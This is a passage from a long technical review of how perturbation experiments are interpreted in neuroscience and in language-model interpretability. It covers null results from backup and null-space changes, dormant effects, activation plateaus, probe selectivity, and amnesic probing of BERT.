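which is −1 for OR, 1 for AND and 0 when the units don't interact. Testing pairs is not always enough either. If any one of three units suffices, every single and double removal gives a null result, and only removing all three reveals that they matter.

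Calculating Shapley values exactly for n components requires testing 2ⁿ combinations. Five brain areas need 32, more than the 21 sessions Katz and colleagues devoted to silencing LIP alone. Twenty units need about a million, and the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small need about 2 × 10⁴³. Testing every pair of heads takes only 10,296 combinations. Shapley values can also be estimated from a random sample of the orders in which heads are switched on. Sampling 400 orders takes about 57,600 runs per prompt. If switching on a head always changes the output by between 0 and 1, the standard error for each head is then at most 0.025, which is precise enough to find the few heads that matter most.

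Jazayeri and Afraz see the same difficulty in brains. They cite work on fruit fly larvae that linked particular movements to particular sets of neurons by screening large numbers of random perturbations. They think this approach needs cheap, fast experiments and may fail in larger nervous systems, where there are too many combinations to test.

Removing many units at once also moves the system further from its normal states. The Shapley value averages over all of these damaged states, so in the backup system h and b each get a value of 1/2, although b contributes nothing until h fails. An experimenter who wants to know what b does in the intact system still has to record b's activity there.

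## Null results caused by perturbations that are ignored or corrected

Behaviour can stay the same after a perturbation even when no other unit takes over from the perturbed ones. The readout may be insensitive to the direction in which activity moved, or the system may bring activity back before the change can reach the output. Behaviour alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but recordings often can, because an ignored change can last while a corrected one fades.

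### Changes that cancel out

Let three units drive two muscles, so that muscle 1 receives h1 + h2 and muscle 2 receives h2 + h3. As a matrix, with a semicolon between the rows for the two muscles, the readout is

W = [1 1 0; 0 1 1]

The null space of W contains every change v for which Wv = 0, which here means v = (1, −1, 1) and its multiples. This v changes muscle 1 by 1 − 1 = 0 and muscle 2 by −1 + 1 = 0. A change a hundred times larger in the same direction would still move neither muscle, but raising h1 alone by 1 would move muscle 1.

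Any readout with more inputs than outputs has a null space, usually a large one. If 1,000 units drive 10 muscles, at least 990 of the 1,000 dimensions have no effect on the muscles. By the √(k/N) rule, a random step of length 1 has a component of only about 0.1 in the directions that affect the muscles.

A change in the null space still alters the individual terms of the sum. In the example, muscle 1 receives more input from unit 1 and less from unit 2. Grant and colleagues therefore treat such a change as harmless to claims about the total but potentially harmful to claims about single connections.

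They extend the idea from one matrix to everything downstream of the perturbed layer. Call that whole computation ψ, and let X be a set of states. The behavioural null space is then

N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}

Despite its name, this set need not be a vector space. In the four-unit example, it contains the step that lowers h1 by 1 but not the step twice as long, because the longer step turns one of the choices into a guess.

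### Preparing a movement without making it

While a monkey plans a reach and waits for the signal to start, neurons in its motor cortex are active but its arm stays still. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, proposed that the planning activity cancels out at the muscles. They fitted a linear map from neural activity to muscle activity during movement, then applied it to the waiting period. Most of the planning activity fell in the map's null space, like the pattern (1, −1, 1) above. They found evidence of the same arrangement between premotor cortex, where much of the planning activity occurs, and primary motor cortex.

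This evidence comes from recordings, so it shows only that cancellation could keep the arm still. If it does, the preparatory activity has no immediate effect but a large effect later. Suppose a circuit has two variables, n and p, the muscles follow p, and the start signal copies n into p. Raising n by 1 during the wait has no effect on the muscles until the signal comes, and then the movement is off by 1. An experimenter who watched the arm only during the wait would conclude that n is irrelevant, although it determines the whole movement.

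A perturbation in the null space of a readout at one moment can still affect later steps of the computation. An experimenter who perturbs preparatory activity therefore has to measure the movement that follows it.

### When only the sign matters

A readout can also be sensitive to a direction yet unaffected by some large changes along it. Grant and colleagues call a subspace behaviourally binary if it affects later processing only through the signs of its coordinates. Two states that differ only within such a subspace produce the same output if their coordinates there have the same signs, however far apart the states are.

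Suppose two variables, a and b, vary together. Coordinate b is positive for one answer and negative for the other, and its size depends on a. When a is high, b is 3 or −3. When a is low, b is 1 or −1. The experimenter patches b = 1 from a run with low a into a run where a is high and b is 3. This combination never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change because b is still positive. Patching b = −1 into a run where b is 1 moves the coordinate by the same distance, 2, but reverses the answer.

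The first patch supports only the narrow conclusion that later layers don't use the difference between 1 and 3. Testing whether they use b at all requires a source run in which b has the opposite sign. If the source and target runs share an answer, patching will give a null result even for a coordinate that fully controls the answer.

Grant and colleagues consider the divergence in this case harmless if the goal is to find which directions affect the output. They stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made, and an experimenter may even want to perturb a supposed null space to check that it is null.

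### Perturbations that motor cortex undoes

A brain circuit keeps running after a perturbation, and its own connections can remove the change. In the preprint *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) observed this in two monkeys. The monkeys waited for a go cue and then reached for one of several targets. On random trials, light excited neurons in premotor or primary motor cortex for 200 milliseconds, at one of several points between the start of the trial and the reach.

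The light strongly changed firing up to about 2 millimetres away. It displaced the population's activity by more than the largest distance between any two states in unperturbed trials. The monkeys' hands still followed their normal paths whenever the light came on. The only behavioural effect the researchers describe was a modest delay in starting the reach when they stimulated premotor cortex at the go cue.

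After the light went off, activity quickly returned to its usual course, even though the light had pushed it partly in directions that the task uses. At one site, the researchers recorded 205 neurons and summarised most of the task-related variation in 18 dimensions. A random push would have about √(18/205), or 0.3, of its length in those dimensions. The actual push had significantly more, and a standard model fitted to normal trials wrongly predicted that this part would fade slowly.

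O'Shea and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing the dimensions in which activity varies most from the dimensions that determine what the activity does next. These can differ even in a circuit with one excitatory cell and one inhibitory cell. Let e and i be their activities relative to baseline, and let both cells take the value 3(e − i) at the next step. Light raises e by 1, so activity goes from (1, 0) to (3, 3) and then to (0, 0). Ordinary inputs produce the same sequence, so a recording would show a lot of variation in the direction where both cells rise together. But that direction has no influence on the next step, because excitation and inhibition cancel.

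They tested the idea in simulated networks of 1,500 to 2,500 cells, in which the task's dynamics occupied 1% of the dimensions. They fitted the networks only to trials without stimulation. When they excited random groups of excitatory cells, the networks reproduced both the large displacement along the high-variance dimensions and its fast decay. The displacement along the dimensions that govern the task was small, about what a perturbation in a random direction would produce (√(1/100), or 0.1).

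Fast decay can't be the whole reason for the null result, though. The displacement lasted as long as the light, and on some trials the light came on as the monkey began to move. On those trials, motor cortex was in a very abnormal state for 200 milliseconds, yet the hand still moved normally. Whatever reads the activity must have been largely insensitive to the displacement, so the perturbation was probably both ignored and corrected.

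The decay could also occur because other brain regions pull motor cortex along a fixed path, in which case every perturbation should fade quickly. To test this, the researchers passed electric current into the same areas in two other monkeys. The current produced more complicated and longer-lasting changes in activity, and their longer duration is evidence against a fixed path. In some sessions, mostly when they stimulated primary motor cortex during the reach, the current also visibly bent the path of the hand.

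The more the current distorted the task-related part of the activity, the more behaviour changed. O'Shea and colleagues conclude that stimulation affects the reach only to the extent that it alters activity in the subspace governing the task. They may be right, but the evidence is a correlation between two effects of the same current, and a current that spread further might have increased both.

The light pushed activity a long way in directions where natural activity varies a lot, and the reach didn't change. This weakens the earlier argument for a common way of choosing what to perturb, which favours such directions because they seemed more likely than random ones to affect behaviour. World Wide's *Relating circuit dynamics to computation*, the abstract of a talk on motor preparation, makes the general point that a small change along one dimension may affect a computation more than a large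 change along another.

### Pushing along and away from a line attractor

Some circuits keep changes to their activity in one direction and remove changes in others. In a line attractor, for example, activity can rest at any point along a line of states. If an input moves the activity along the line, the activity stays near its new position after the input ends, but if the input moves it off the line, it returns to the line.

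Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, tested this in the hypothalamus of male mice. They studied neurons that take part in aggression and also respond when a mouse only watches other mice fight, so they could keep the mouse's head fixed in place, as the method requires. They recorded the neurons while the mouse watched a fight, fitted a model to find one slow and one fast dimension, and removed the fighting mice. Then they used holograms to aim light at the five suitable neurons that contributed most to one dimension or the other, in 2-second pulses 20 seconds apart.

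Activity rose with each pulse to neurons of the slow dimension and didn't return to its starting level between pulses, although the increase levelled off after the third. Pulses to neurons of the fast dimension pushed activity off the line, and it fell back before the next pulse. In another test, the researchers first moved activity along the line and then pushed it off. Activity returned to its new position on the line, not to the original baseline.

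The timescales explain the difference. Vinograd and colleagues give a range of about 50 to 200 seconds for the time constant of the slow dimension. If a change in activity decays exponentially, 67% to 90% of it remains after 20 seconds, compared with less than 2% for a time constant of 5 seconds.

Neither on-manifold nor off-manifold stimulation noticeably changed what the mouse did, so an experimenter who looked only at behaviour would report the same null result for both. The recordings show that the two results need different explanations. The off-manifold change disappeared within seconds, so anything that depends on a lasting change could not respond to it. The on-manifold change persisted, but a head-fixed mouse with no opponent can't attack, so the experiment had no good way to reveal an effect on aggression. The on-manifold null result therefore doesn't show that position along the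 line has no influence on behaviour.

An experimenter who can record during the perturbation should ask how long the change lasted and whether the behaviour could have depended on it in that time. If the change lasted 5 seconds, behaviour measured 20 seconds later can't show what the change would have done had it continued.

### Plateaus in language models

Language models also suppress small perturbations, but they do so across layers. If an experimenter slightly changes the residual stream at an early layer, the stream near the end of the network often hardly changes. As the perturbation grows, the change near the end stays nearly flat at first and then rises quickly. Researchers call the flat part an activation plateau.

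The length of the plateau depends on the direction of the perturbation. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, researchers rotated the residual stream at the last token by increasing angles, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the stream moved at the second-to-last layer. They computed difference-of-means directions by subtracting the average activity for one class of prompts from the average for another, such as English sentences and the same sentences in Mandarin. Rotating towards them produced a strong response at much smaller angles than rotating in random directions. Directions from sparse autoencoders mostly behaved like random ones.

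The same pattern appeared when the researchers added a vector without fixing the length. For the language direction in Gemma, it also appeared when they measured the change in the model's output probabilities. The plateau was shorter when they perturbed a later layer, which fits the idea that each layer removes part of the change.

One possible reason is that these models represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must then overlap, so each active feature slightly changes the measured values of the others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress small, accidental amounts of each feature. Suppose a layer passes a feature on only if its value exceeds 0.5. A push along that feature's direction gets through once it is longer than 0.5. In a stream with 2,048 dimensions and 10,000 features in unrelated directions, a random push of length 1 has a component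 of only about 0.085 along even its best-matched feature. A random push would therefore have to be about 6 units long, roughly 12 times the length of the direct push, before any feature got through.

Other kinds of robustness could also produce plateaus, and the experiments don't show which one is responsible. They do make it less likely that the random directions failed only because natural activity never varies along them. The researchers built those directions from differences between the model's own states on ordinary text, which favours directions with high natural variance. As in motor cortex, a direction's variance was a poor predictor of its influence.

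In steering experiments, a null result at one strength is weak evidence that a direction is irrelevant. The experimenter can increase the strength until the output changes, then compare that strength with what control directions need. If a direction needs as much strength as a random one, the experiment gives no evidence that it has special influence. But greater strength also moves activity further from its natural states, so an effect that appears only at the highest strengths is harder to interpret.

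The finding about sparse autoencoders concerns single features from the dictionary. It doesn't contradict the earlier finding that replacing a state with its autoencoder reconstruction disturbs predictions more than a random change of equal size, because that finding concerned the autoencoder's total reconstruction error.

### Dormant changes

A perturbation can have no visible effect because the experimenter never tested the situation in which it matters. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and built a small network to demonstrate one.

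The network has three possible answers, A, B and C, and its last layer receives four units, u1 to u4. A separate context value, c, stands for information arriving from elsewhere. Since u4 is always 0, the scores are

A = u1 + u2 + 0.5u3

B = 0.25

C = u3 + c − 1

The highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B. The experimenter patches a state that normally leads to answer B to make it produce A. The patch works, but it activates u3, which is inactive on all natural inputs. The question is whether the patched state behaves like a natural A state.

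| State | u1, u2, u3 | Score of A | Score of C | Answer is C when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | c − 1 | c > 1.5 |
| Natural B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | c − 1 | c > 1.25 |
| Patched from B to A | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.25 | c − 0.5 | c > 0.75 |

When c is below 0.75, the patched state gives the same answer as the first natural A state, with the same scores for A and B. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the natural state still gives A but the patched one gives C. Above 1.25, both give C. Grant and colleagues say only that c would not naturally cause answer C below 1. Based on the scores, the limit is 1.25, so the range in which the patched state gives the wrong answer is twice as wide as a limit of 1 would imply.

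If every test uses c = 0, more tests won't help. Even varied contexts can miss a rare failure. If the experimenter draws 100 contexts at random and sees no effect in any of them, the perturbation could still matter in up to about 3% of contexts, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 contexts. These figures apply only to the kind of context sampled, so a null result on short factual prompts gives no such limit for long conversations.

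The motor cortex experiment shows a mild version of the same problem. Shining light on premotor cortex at the same time as the go cue delayed the start of the reach. Someone who had stimulated only during the reach would have reported no effect on behaviour.

Measuring more than the winning answer can sometimes expose a dormant change early. In the small network, the patch raises the score of C by 0.5 in every context, even where C cannot win. An experimenter who compared all three scores would notice the change at c = 0, because the context only adds to the score. If the network first set negative values of C to zero, the change would stay hidden until c exceeded 0.5.

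### Labelling small effects as harmless

The software library *reward-lens* includes an automatic rule for such cases. It works on reward models, which give each answer to a prompt a single score. The experimenter takes a preferred and a less preferred answer, patches one component at a time, and measures how much the score changes. If a patched state is off-manifold by the library's Mahalanobis test, the rule classifies the divergence as harmless when the score change is less than 10% of the original score difference between the two answers, and as pernicious otherwise. According to the documentation, the harmless divergences plausibly lie in the null space.

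But a small effect on one pair of answers is a null result in only one context. Suppose an experimenter replaced the first natural A state in the small network with the patched state and applied a rule of this kind to the score of A. At c = 0 neither that score nor the answer would change, so the rule would classify the replacement as harmless and could not detect that it changes the answer to C at c = 1. A reward model also has only one output, so it has no losing score that could show early signs of such a change.

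A small effect can also have other causes. In the library's own tests on one pair of answers, the last MLP layer of a reward model contributed 5.60 points to the difference in score, more than any other component, yet patching the late MLP layers had almost no effect. The suggested explanation is that parallel routes compensate. If so, the rule would wrongly attribute the small effect to a null space rather than to backup by other components.

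The score shift that the 10% limit allows also depends on the pair. In the same model, the two answers' scores differed by an average of 9.4 points for pairs about safety and 4.5 for pairs about correctness. A patch that shifts the score by 0.6 points would therefore count as harmless on a typical safety pair but pernicious on a typical correctness pair.

The pernicious label has the opposite problem. The library's Mahalanobis limit of 2, taken literally, would flag nearly every natural state, so the labels would depend on effect size alone. The library also computes a reliability score, the share of components without a pernicious label, and warns the user if the score falls below 0.7. Components that really matter would therefore lower the score. With 64 components, the warning would appear whenever 20 or more had an effect of at least 10%, even if every patch had produced an ordinary state.

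Grant and colleagues outline a stricter test. The experimenter uses local principal components to find v, the part of the patched state that lies off the manifold, and adds it to many different natural states. The experimenter calls v harmless only if the largest change in output stays below a limit chosen beforehand. One clear failure is enough to reject the label, whereas an average could hide it. Grant and colleagues warn that the test is still approximate and may miss dormant changes, since it covers only the contexts the experimenter thought to include.

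## What a non-selective change in behaviour can and cannot show

A perturbation sometimes changes behaviour in a way that doesn't match what the perturbed activity is thought to represent. A rat may get worse at telling sounds apart no matter where in its auditory cortex an experimenter shines light, or a language model may start repeating itself no matter which concept is amplified. Unlike a null result, such a change shows that the perturbation affected behaviour, but it is much weaker evidence about what the perturbed activity represents.

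In Jazayeri and Afraz's test, the experimenter drives the system from several starting states to the same target state, and the outcome is non-selective if the resulting behaviours don't converge. Suppose a monkey reports the direction of moving dots. Let x be the direction on the screen, t the direction that the stimulated cells prefer, and y the monkey's report. Over a small range of directions, we can fit

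y = ax + bt + c

If the stimulation completely determined behaviour, b would be 1, and a and c would be 0. A bias independent of the cells' preferences gives a = 1, b = 0 and a non-zero c. A general loss of sensitivity gives a < 1 and b = 0.

Complete control is rare. In the classic microstimulation experiment, the current biased the monkey's judgements but did not replace them, so a and b were both above zero. Researchers still count this result as selective because b was positive, which they could only establish by stimulating sites with different preferences. With a single site, t never varies, so an effect of the cells' preference can't be distinguished from a fixed bias.

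### Other meanings of selectivity

In research on networks, "selectivity" often describes an intervention or a decoder instead of an outcome. An intervention is selective if it changes only the variable that the experimenter meant to change. This kind of selectivity concerns internal activity, so it does not determine whether the outcome is selective. In the four-unit example, flipping h1 changes only h1, but performance falls non-selectively to the level of guessing.

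Selectivity has another meaning for probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe reads a property from a network's activity or learns the task from its own training examples. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. They also made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which a probe can learn only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

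A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. Its accuracy on the real task did not show that it was so good at memorising.

The control has to match the shortcut that the probe might use. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would produce a successful patch. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The study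 therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, and all 50 of its main probes still beat this control.

Even a highly selective probe may read a variable that the system ignores, as a probe for h3 would.

### Why general damage is ambiguous

Jazayeri and Afraz quote Weiskrantz's 1968 warning that someone who can report only that a treatment affects a task still has the research to do. Most behaviour depends on many abilities, and damage to any of them can impair it.

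If the radio's missing transistor belonged to the power supply, every station will be noisy, but if it belonged to the circuit for one waveband, only that band will be. Trying other stations can therefore distinguish these two cases. It can't distinguish a transistor missing from the power supply from one missing from the amplifier, because both affect every station, even though the whole programme passes through the amplifier and the power supply carries no information about it.

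At least five explanations can account for a general loss.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The site supports the behaviour without specifying its content | No change at the site, however well targeted, favours a particular answer |
| The perturbation changed several separate variables | A narrower perturbation has a selective effect |
| The same units carry several variables | A coordinated change across the units has a selective effect, but perturbing fewer units does not |
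| Unnatural activity disrupted later processing | Natural values in the same units do no general damage |
| The effect runs through another area | Preventing the change in that area removes the effect |

When units share several variables, a narrower perturbation may not help. Suppose a system must report two variables, a and b, each +1 or −1. It stores them in two units, n1 = a + b and n2 = a − b, and recovers a from the sign of n1 + n2 and b from the sign of n1 − n2. Setting either unit to zero lowers accuracy on both variables from 100% to 75%, as if the unit had only a general supporting role. But if a is −1, adding 2 to both units reverses the report of a and leaves the report of b unchanged. No combination of changes to the units would do this if they had only a supporting role.

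Unnatural activity can also have varied effects that hide a simple mechanism. Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment that stimulated single cones in people's retinas, on a finer scale than natural images do. People reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz suggest that if researchers had begun studying colour vision this way, they might have missed the basic principle that it depends on three types of cone.

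### Stimulating all of auditory cortex, or only one output

*Corticostriatal neurons in auditory cortex drive decisions during auditory discrimination* (Znamenskiy and Zador, 2013) did report a selective effect, using a narrower perturbation. Rats learned to listen to a stream of short tones and go to one of two ports, depending on whether most of the tones were low (5 to 10 kHz) or high (20 to 40 kHz). Neighbouring cells in auditory cortex respond most strongly to similar frequencies, so exciting cells that respond most strongly to high tones should push the rat towards the port for high tones.

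The experimenters first made many types of cell in rats' auditory cortex sensitive to light and stimulated them on up to a quarter of trials. In some sessions the light strongly biased the rats' choices, but the preferred frequency of the nearby cells didn't predict the direction of the bias. The light also flattened the psychometric curve.

Znamenskiy and Zador suggest three explanations. The light may have excited cells projecting from parts of the cortex tuned to other frequencies, activated mainly local interneurons, or driven several output pathways with competing functions. They support the third explanation by noting that 36 of 57 sites biased the rat towards the side opposite the stimulated hemisphere (p = 0.015), as a motor pathway might. The count alone is weaker evidence than this p-value suggests, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

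They then made only the corticostriatal neurons sensitive to light. These cells project to the striatum, a deeper region involved in selecting actions. Exciting them biased choices towards the port for their preferred frequency without impairing performance. Silencing them biased choices the other way and left the slope of the psychometric curve unchanged. Light had neither effect in rats without the light-sensitive proteins.

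The bias from exciting these cells was small. Each session had about 70 stimulated trials, and only one session in 33 showed a significant bias by itself. The pattern appeared only in comparisons between sites with different preferred frequencies.

They also tested whether the effect depended on the rest of the cortex. At seven sites, they silenced auditory cortex with drugs and used light to stimulate the cells' axons in the striatum. The stimulation still biased choices (p = 0.016). That is the smallest value the test can give with seven sites, so the bias must have been in the same direction at all of them.

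Jazayeri and Afraz take the experiment to show the importance of avoiding secondary effects. But the two kinds of stimulation probably also differed in size. Only 4 of 201 recorded cells responded reliably during targeted stimulation, so the light may have disturbed the cortex less. Exciting an equally small random sample of cortical cells would separate the effect of cell type from the effect of size.

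Either way, the general loss in the first experiment didn't mean that auditory cortex plays only a general role, because the stimulated region contained cells whose tuning predicts how they influence the choice.

Later work in mice found a similar contrast in the striatum itself. *Stable representation of sounds in the posterior striatum during flexible auditory decisions* (Guo, Walker and colleagues, 2018) reports that activating neurons there while the sound played biased the mice's choices, whereas inactivating them largely impaired discrimination. The inactivation result alone couldn't have shown whether the region specified the choice or merely supported it.

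*Medial geniculate body and primary auditory cortex* proposes a model in which suppressing a pathway that carries information about the sound can cause a general loss of accuracy. The difference in activity between the left and right striatum drives the choice, and suppressing the input from the thalamus divides the activity on both sides by the same factor. On a standard logistic curve, halving a difference of 2 would reduce correct choices from 88% to 73%. The rat makes more errors without favouring either port.

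### Instructive and permissive areas

An area is instructive if it supplies information that the behaviour uses. It is permissive if the behaviour needs the area to be active but doesn't use any information from it. A permissive area might, for example, supply a steady input that keeps another area responsive.

The distinction comes from work on songbirds by Otchy and colleagues (2015), described in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025). Briefly silencing one forebrain region impaired song, apparently because it disturbed another area further along the pathway. The birds' song recovered after that second area adapted.

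A small model shows how this could happen. It has two downstream cells, one for each response, and each cell fires if its input exceeds 1.2. The stimulus gives an input of 1 to the correct cell and 0 to the other, and a permissive area adds 0.5 to both. The inputs are then 1.5 and 0.5, so only the correct cell fires. Silencing the permissive area leaves inputs of 1 and 0, so neither cell fires. If the cells gradually lower their thresholds to 0.7, the correct response returns.

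Brief silencing can therefore greatly exaggerate an area's role in specifying behaviour. According to Quintana and colleagues, animals with permanent damage to sensory or motor areas of the forebrain are sometimes unaffected or recover within days, although briefly silencing the same areas causes severe deficits. But recovery doesn't prove that the area was permissive, since another area may have taken over its function through learning. Mice recovered from damage to the cortex that processes whisker touch in about two days, and the recovery depended on experience, which fits either explanation.

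Quintana and colleagues designed a three-stage test to separate them. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and silenced the primary visual cortex (V1) on a third of trials, which greatly increased the contrast the mice needed. Next, they silenced V1 throughout every session for six days. By the first full day, the mice's threshold no longer differed significantly from its level without silencing. When the researchers went back to silencing V1 on a third of trials, the deficit returned almost immediately.

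In the model above, silencing the permissive area again would not impair performance, because the lower thresholds work with or without it. Quintana and colleagues therefore conclude that V1 is instructive, and that mice can use other circuits when it is unavailable. They considered whether downstream areas might have readjusted between sessions, when V1 was active. If so, the mice should have done badly at the start of each day of continuous silencing, but their hit rates were similar to those at the end of the previous session (p = 0.82).

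A permissive area could still produce these results if the mice adjusted their decision threshold only while doing the task. Suppose the permissive area adds 0.8 instead of 0.5. A threshold of 1.2 works when the area is active, and 0.7 works when it is silent. When the area becomes active again, the inputs are 1.8 and 0.8. Both exceed 0.7, so both cells fire. The mouse has to raise its threshold, after which silencing the area again causes a deficit. Between sessions, the mouse has no reason to change its threshold. A burst of false alarms just after continuous silencing ended would favour this explanation.

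Continuous light also reduced firing in V1 by only 76% on average, so the mice may have learned to use the remaining activity. But mice with V1 lesions recovered substantially too, which shows that at least part of the recovery doesn't require V1.

### A deficit for faces but not for shoes

Testing other tasks can show that an apparently general loss is specific. Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, studied ML, a region of the macaque brain where most cells respond much more to faces than to other objects. Two monkeys had to find a face, a monkey's body or a shoe among 24 objects on a touchscreen, at ten levels of visibility. The researchers injected muscimol into ML on one side of the brain and used MRI to check where it spread.

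In 11 sessions, the drug reduced accuracy in detecting faces by about 11%. The visibility needed for 50% accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.45. Detection of bodies and shoes did not get significantly worse, and face detection returned to normal on the recovery days. Injections just outside ML caused only a weak, non-significant reduction.

If Sadagopan and colleagues had tested only faces, the deficit could have been due to poor eyesight, low motivation or trouble using the touchscreen. Trials with other objects required the same abilities, so these explanations are unlikely. The monkeys also started about as many trials as usual. The researchers compared the deficits directly and found a significantly larger one for faces than for bodies or shoes. The direct comparison matters because a significant deficit for faces and a non-significant one for shoes could still be about the same size.

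They acknowledge that there may have been a weak general effect. The average deficits for bodies and shoes were not exactly zero, and about a quarter of the injected volume lay outside ML, so some of the drug may have reached neighbouring regions that respond to bodies.

Silencing ML made the monkeys miss faces, but this shows selectivity only between categories. Jazayeri and Afraz's test requires driving ML to a chosen state and producing the matching behaviour, which the researchers did not do. ML could still have a permissive role in face detection if it kept a second face area responsive, although its cells' detailed responses to facial features make an instructive role more likely.

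### Removing grammatical information from a language model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. BERT is a language model trained to fill in missing words. For each property, they trained linear classifiers to predict it from the model's last layer, removed the directions that the classifiers used, and repeated this until new classifiers did no better than always guessing the most common answer. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then measured how well the model could still predict words.

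Removing many directions could damage any prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. If removing random directions did less damage, they concluded that the property was important for word prediction. If it did as much damage or more, they concluded that they had no evidence that the model used the property.

For two properties, the starts and ends of phrases, removal did not reduce accuracy, although probes could decode both well. The table shows the results for three others in the version of the task where BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy there was 94.1% before any removal. The table also includes results from *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025), which repeated the experiment and also tried a gentler method called mean projection.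 This method removes only one direction per class, the one that separates the class's average activity from the average of all the other classes.

| Method | Property | Directions removed | Accuracy without the property | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | Syntactic relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| | Detailed part of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
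| | Broad part of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| INLP, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | Syntactic relation | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| | Detailed part of speech | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| | Broad part of speech | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | Syntactic relation | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| | Detailed part of speech | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| | Broad part of speech | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In the original experiment, removing syntactic relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82, so only about 5 points could be due to the property itself. Each removal took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's state, which leaves little information of any kind. Removing broad parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 points, while the matching random removal lowered it by about 4, so most of that loss was specific to the property.

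Repeating the experiment reversed the result for two of the three properties. For the detailed parts of speech, INLP removed 765 directions instead of 585, and removing random directions now did more damage than removing the property. Mean projection passed the test for all three, and so did LEACE, a related method that provably removes all linear information about a property.

But removing random directions is a weak control for these gentler methods. On average, 41 random directions out of 768 contain about 5% of the variance in the model's activity, and directions that separate class averages probably contain more. A stricter control would assign words to classes at random and remove the directions that separate the averages of those classes. Chance differences between averages tend to lie along directions in which activity varies a lot, so this control would remove an amount of variance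 closer to what the real intervention removes.

Elazar and colleagues also gave the model the correct value of the missing property and retrained its output layer. If this restored accuracy, they inferred that losing the property was enough to explain the damage. But when BERT had to predict a hidden word, supplying the word's broad part of speech raised accuracy to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. The label gives the model new information about the hidden word, which could compensate for damage to other properties.

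The pattern of errors is more convincing than average accuracy, which would look much the same for many kinds of damage. Removing information about broad part of speech lowered accuracy on hidden words by 66 points for determiners (words such as "the") and 74 for conjunctions, but only 9 for nouns. Random removal lowered accuracy by 5 points for conjunctions and did not lower it for determiners. After the part-of-speech removal, the model often replaced a grammatical word with a noun or verb, for example "and" with "rotate". A loss of part-of-speech information should cause this kind of mistake.

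### Measuring what an intervention changed

Examining the altered activity itself is a more direct check. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses separately trained probes to measure whether an intervention changed the intended property (completeness) and whether it left another property alone (selectivity).

They studied sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door". The intended property was whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural. The other was the number of the noun just before the verb, here "keys". If an intervention is supposed to change the subject's number to plural, a perfectly complete one makes the probe certain that it is plural. In general,

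completeness = 1 − δ(P, P*)

where P is the probe's distribution over the possible values after the intervention, P* is the distribution it should produce, and δ is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions.

If the aim is to remove the property, the probe should give each of its k values the same probability, so P* is a uniform distribution. The largest possible distance from a uniform distribution is (k − 1)/k, and the formula becomes

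completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(P, P*)

For the other property, the probe's distribution should stay as it was:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest distance that any change could produce. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either one is low.

Suppose an intervention is meant to remove the subject's number, but the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9. The distance from an even split is 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the distance is 0.2 and m is 0.9, so selectivity is about 0.78. Reliability is then only 0.32.

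In BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers but moves activity to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of removing it, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. Gradient-based methods were also fairly complete, but their selectivity was only about 0.4. Every method became less selective when the intervention was strong enough.

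AlterRep was slightly less selective than INLP as an intervention, but its outcome was more selective. At most intervention strengths, BERT's accuracy at choosing the verb form fell from 98.6% to nearly zero, so it almost always chose the form for the opposite number. Removing grammatical number completely could only reduce the model to guessing, because a state with no number favours neither verb form. A perfect removal should therefore cause a general loss. To find out whether a property specifies the answer, it is better to change its value than to remove it.

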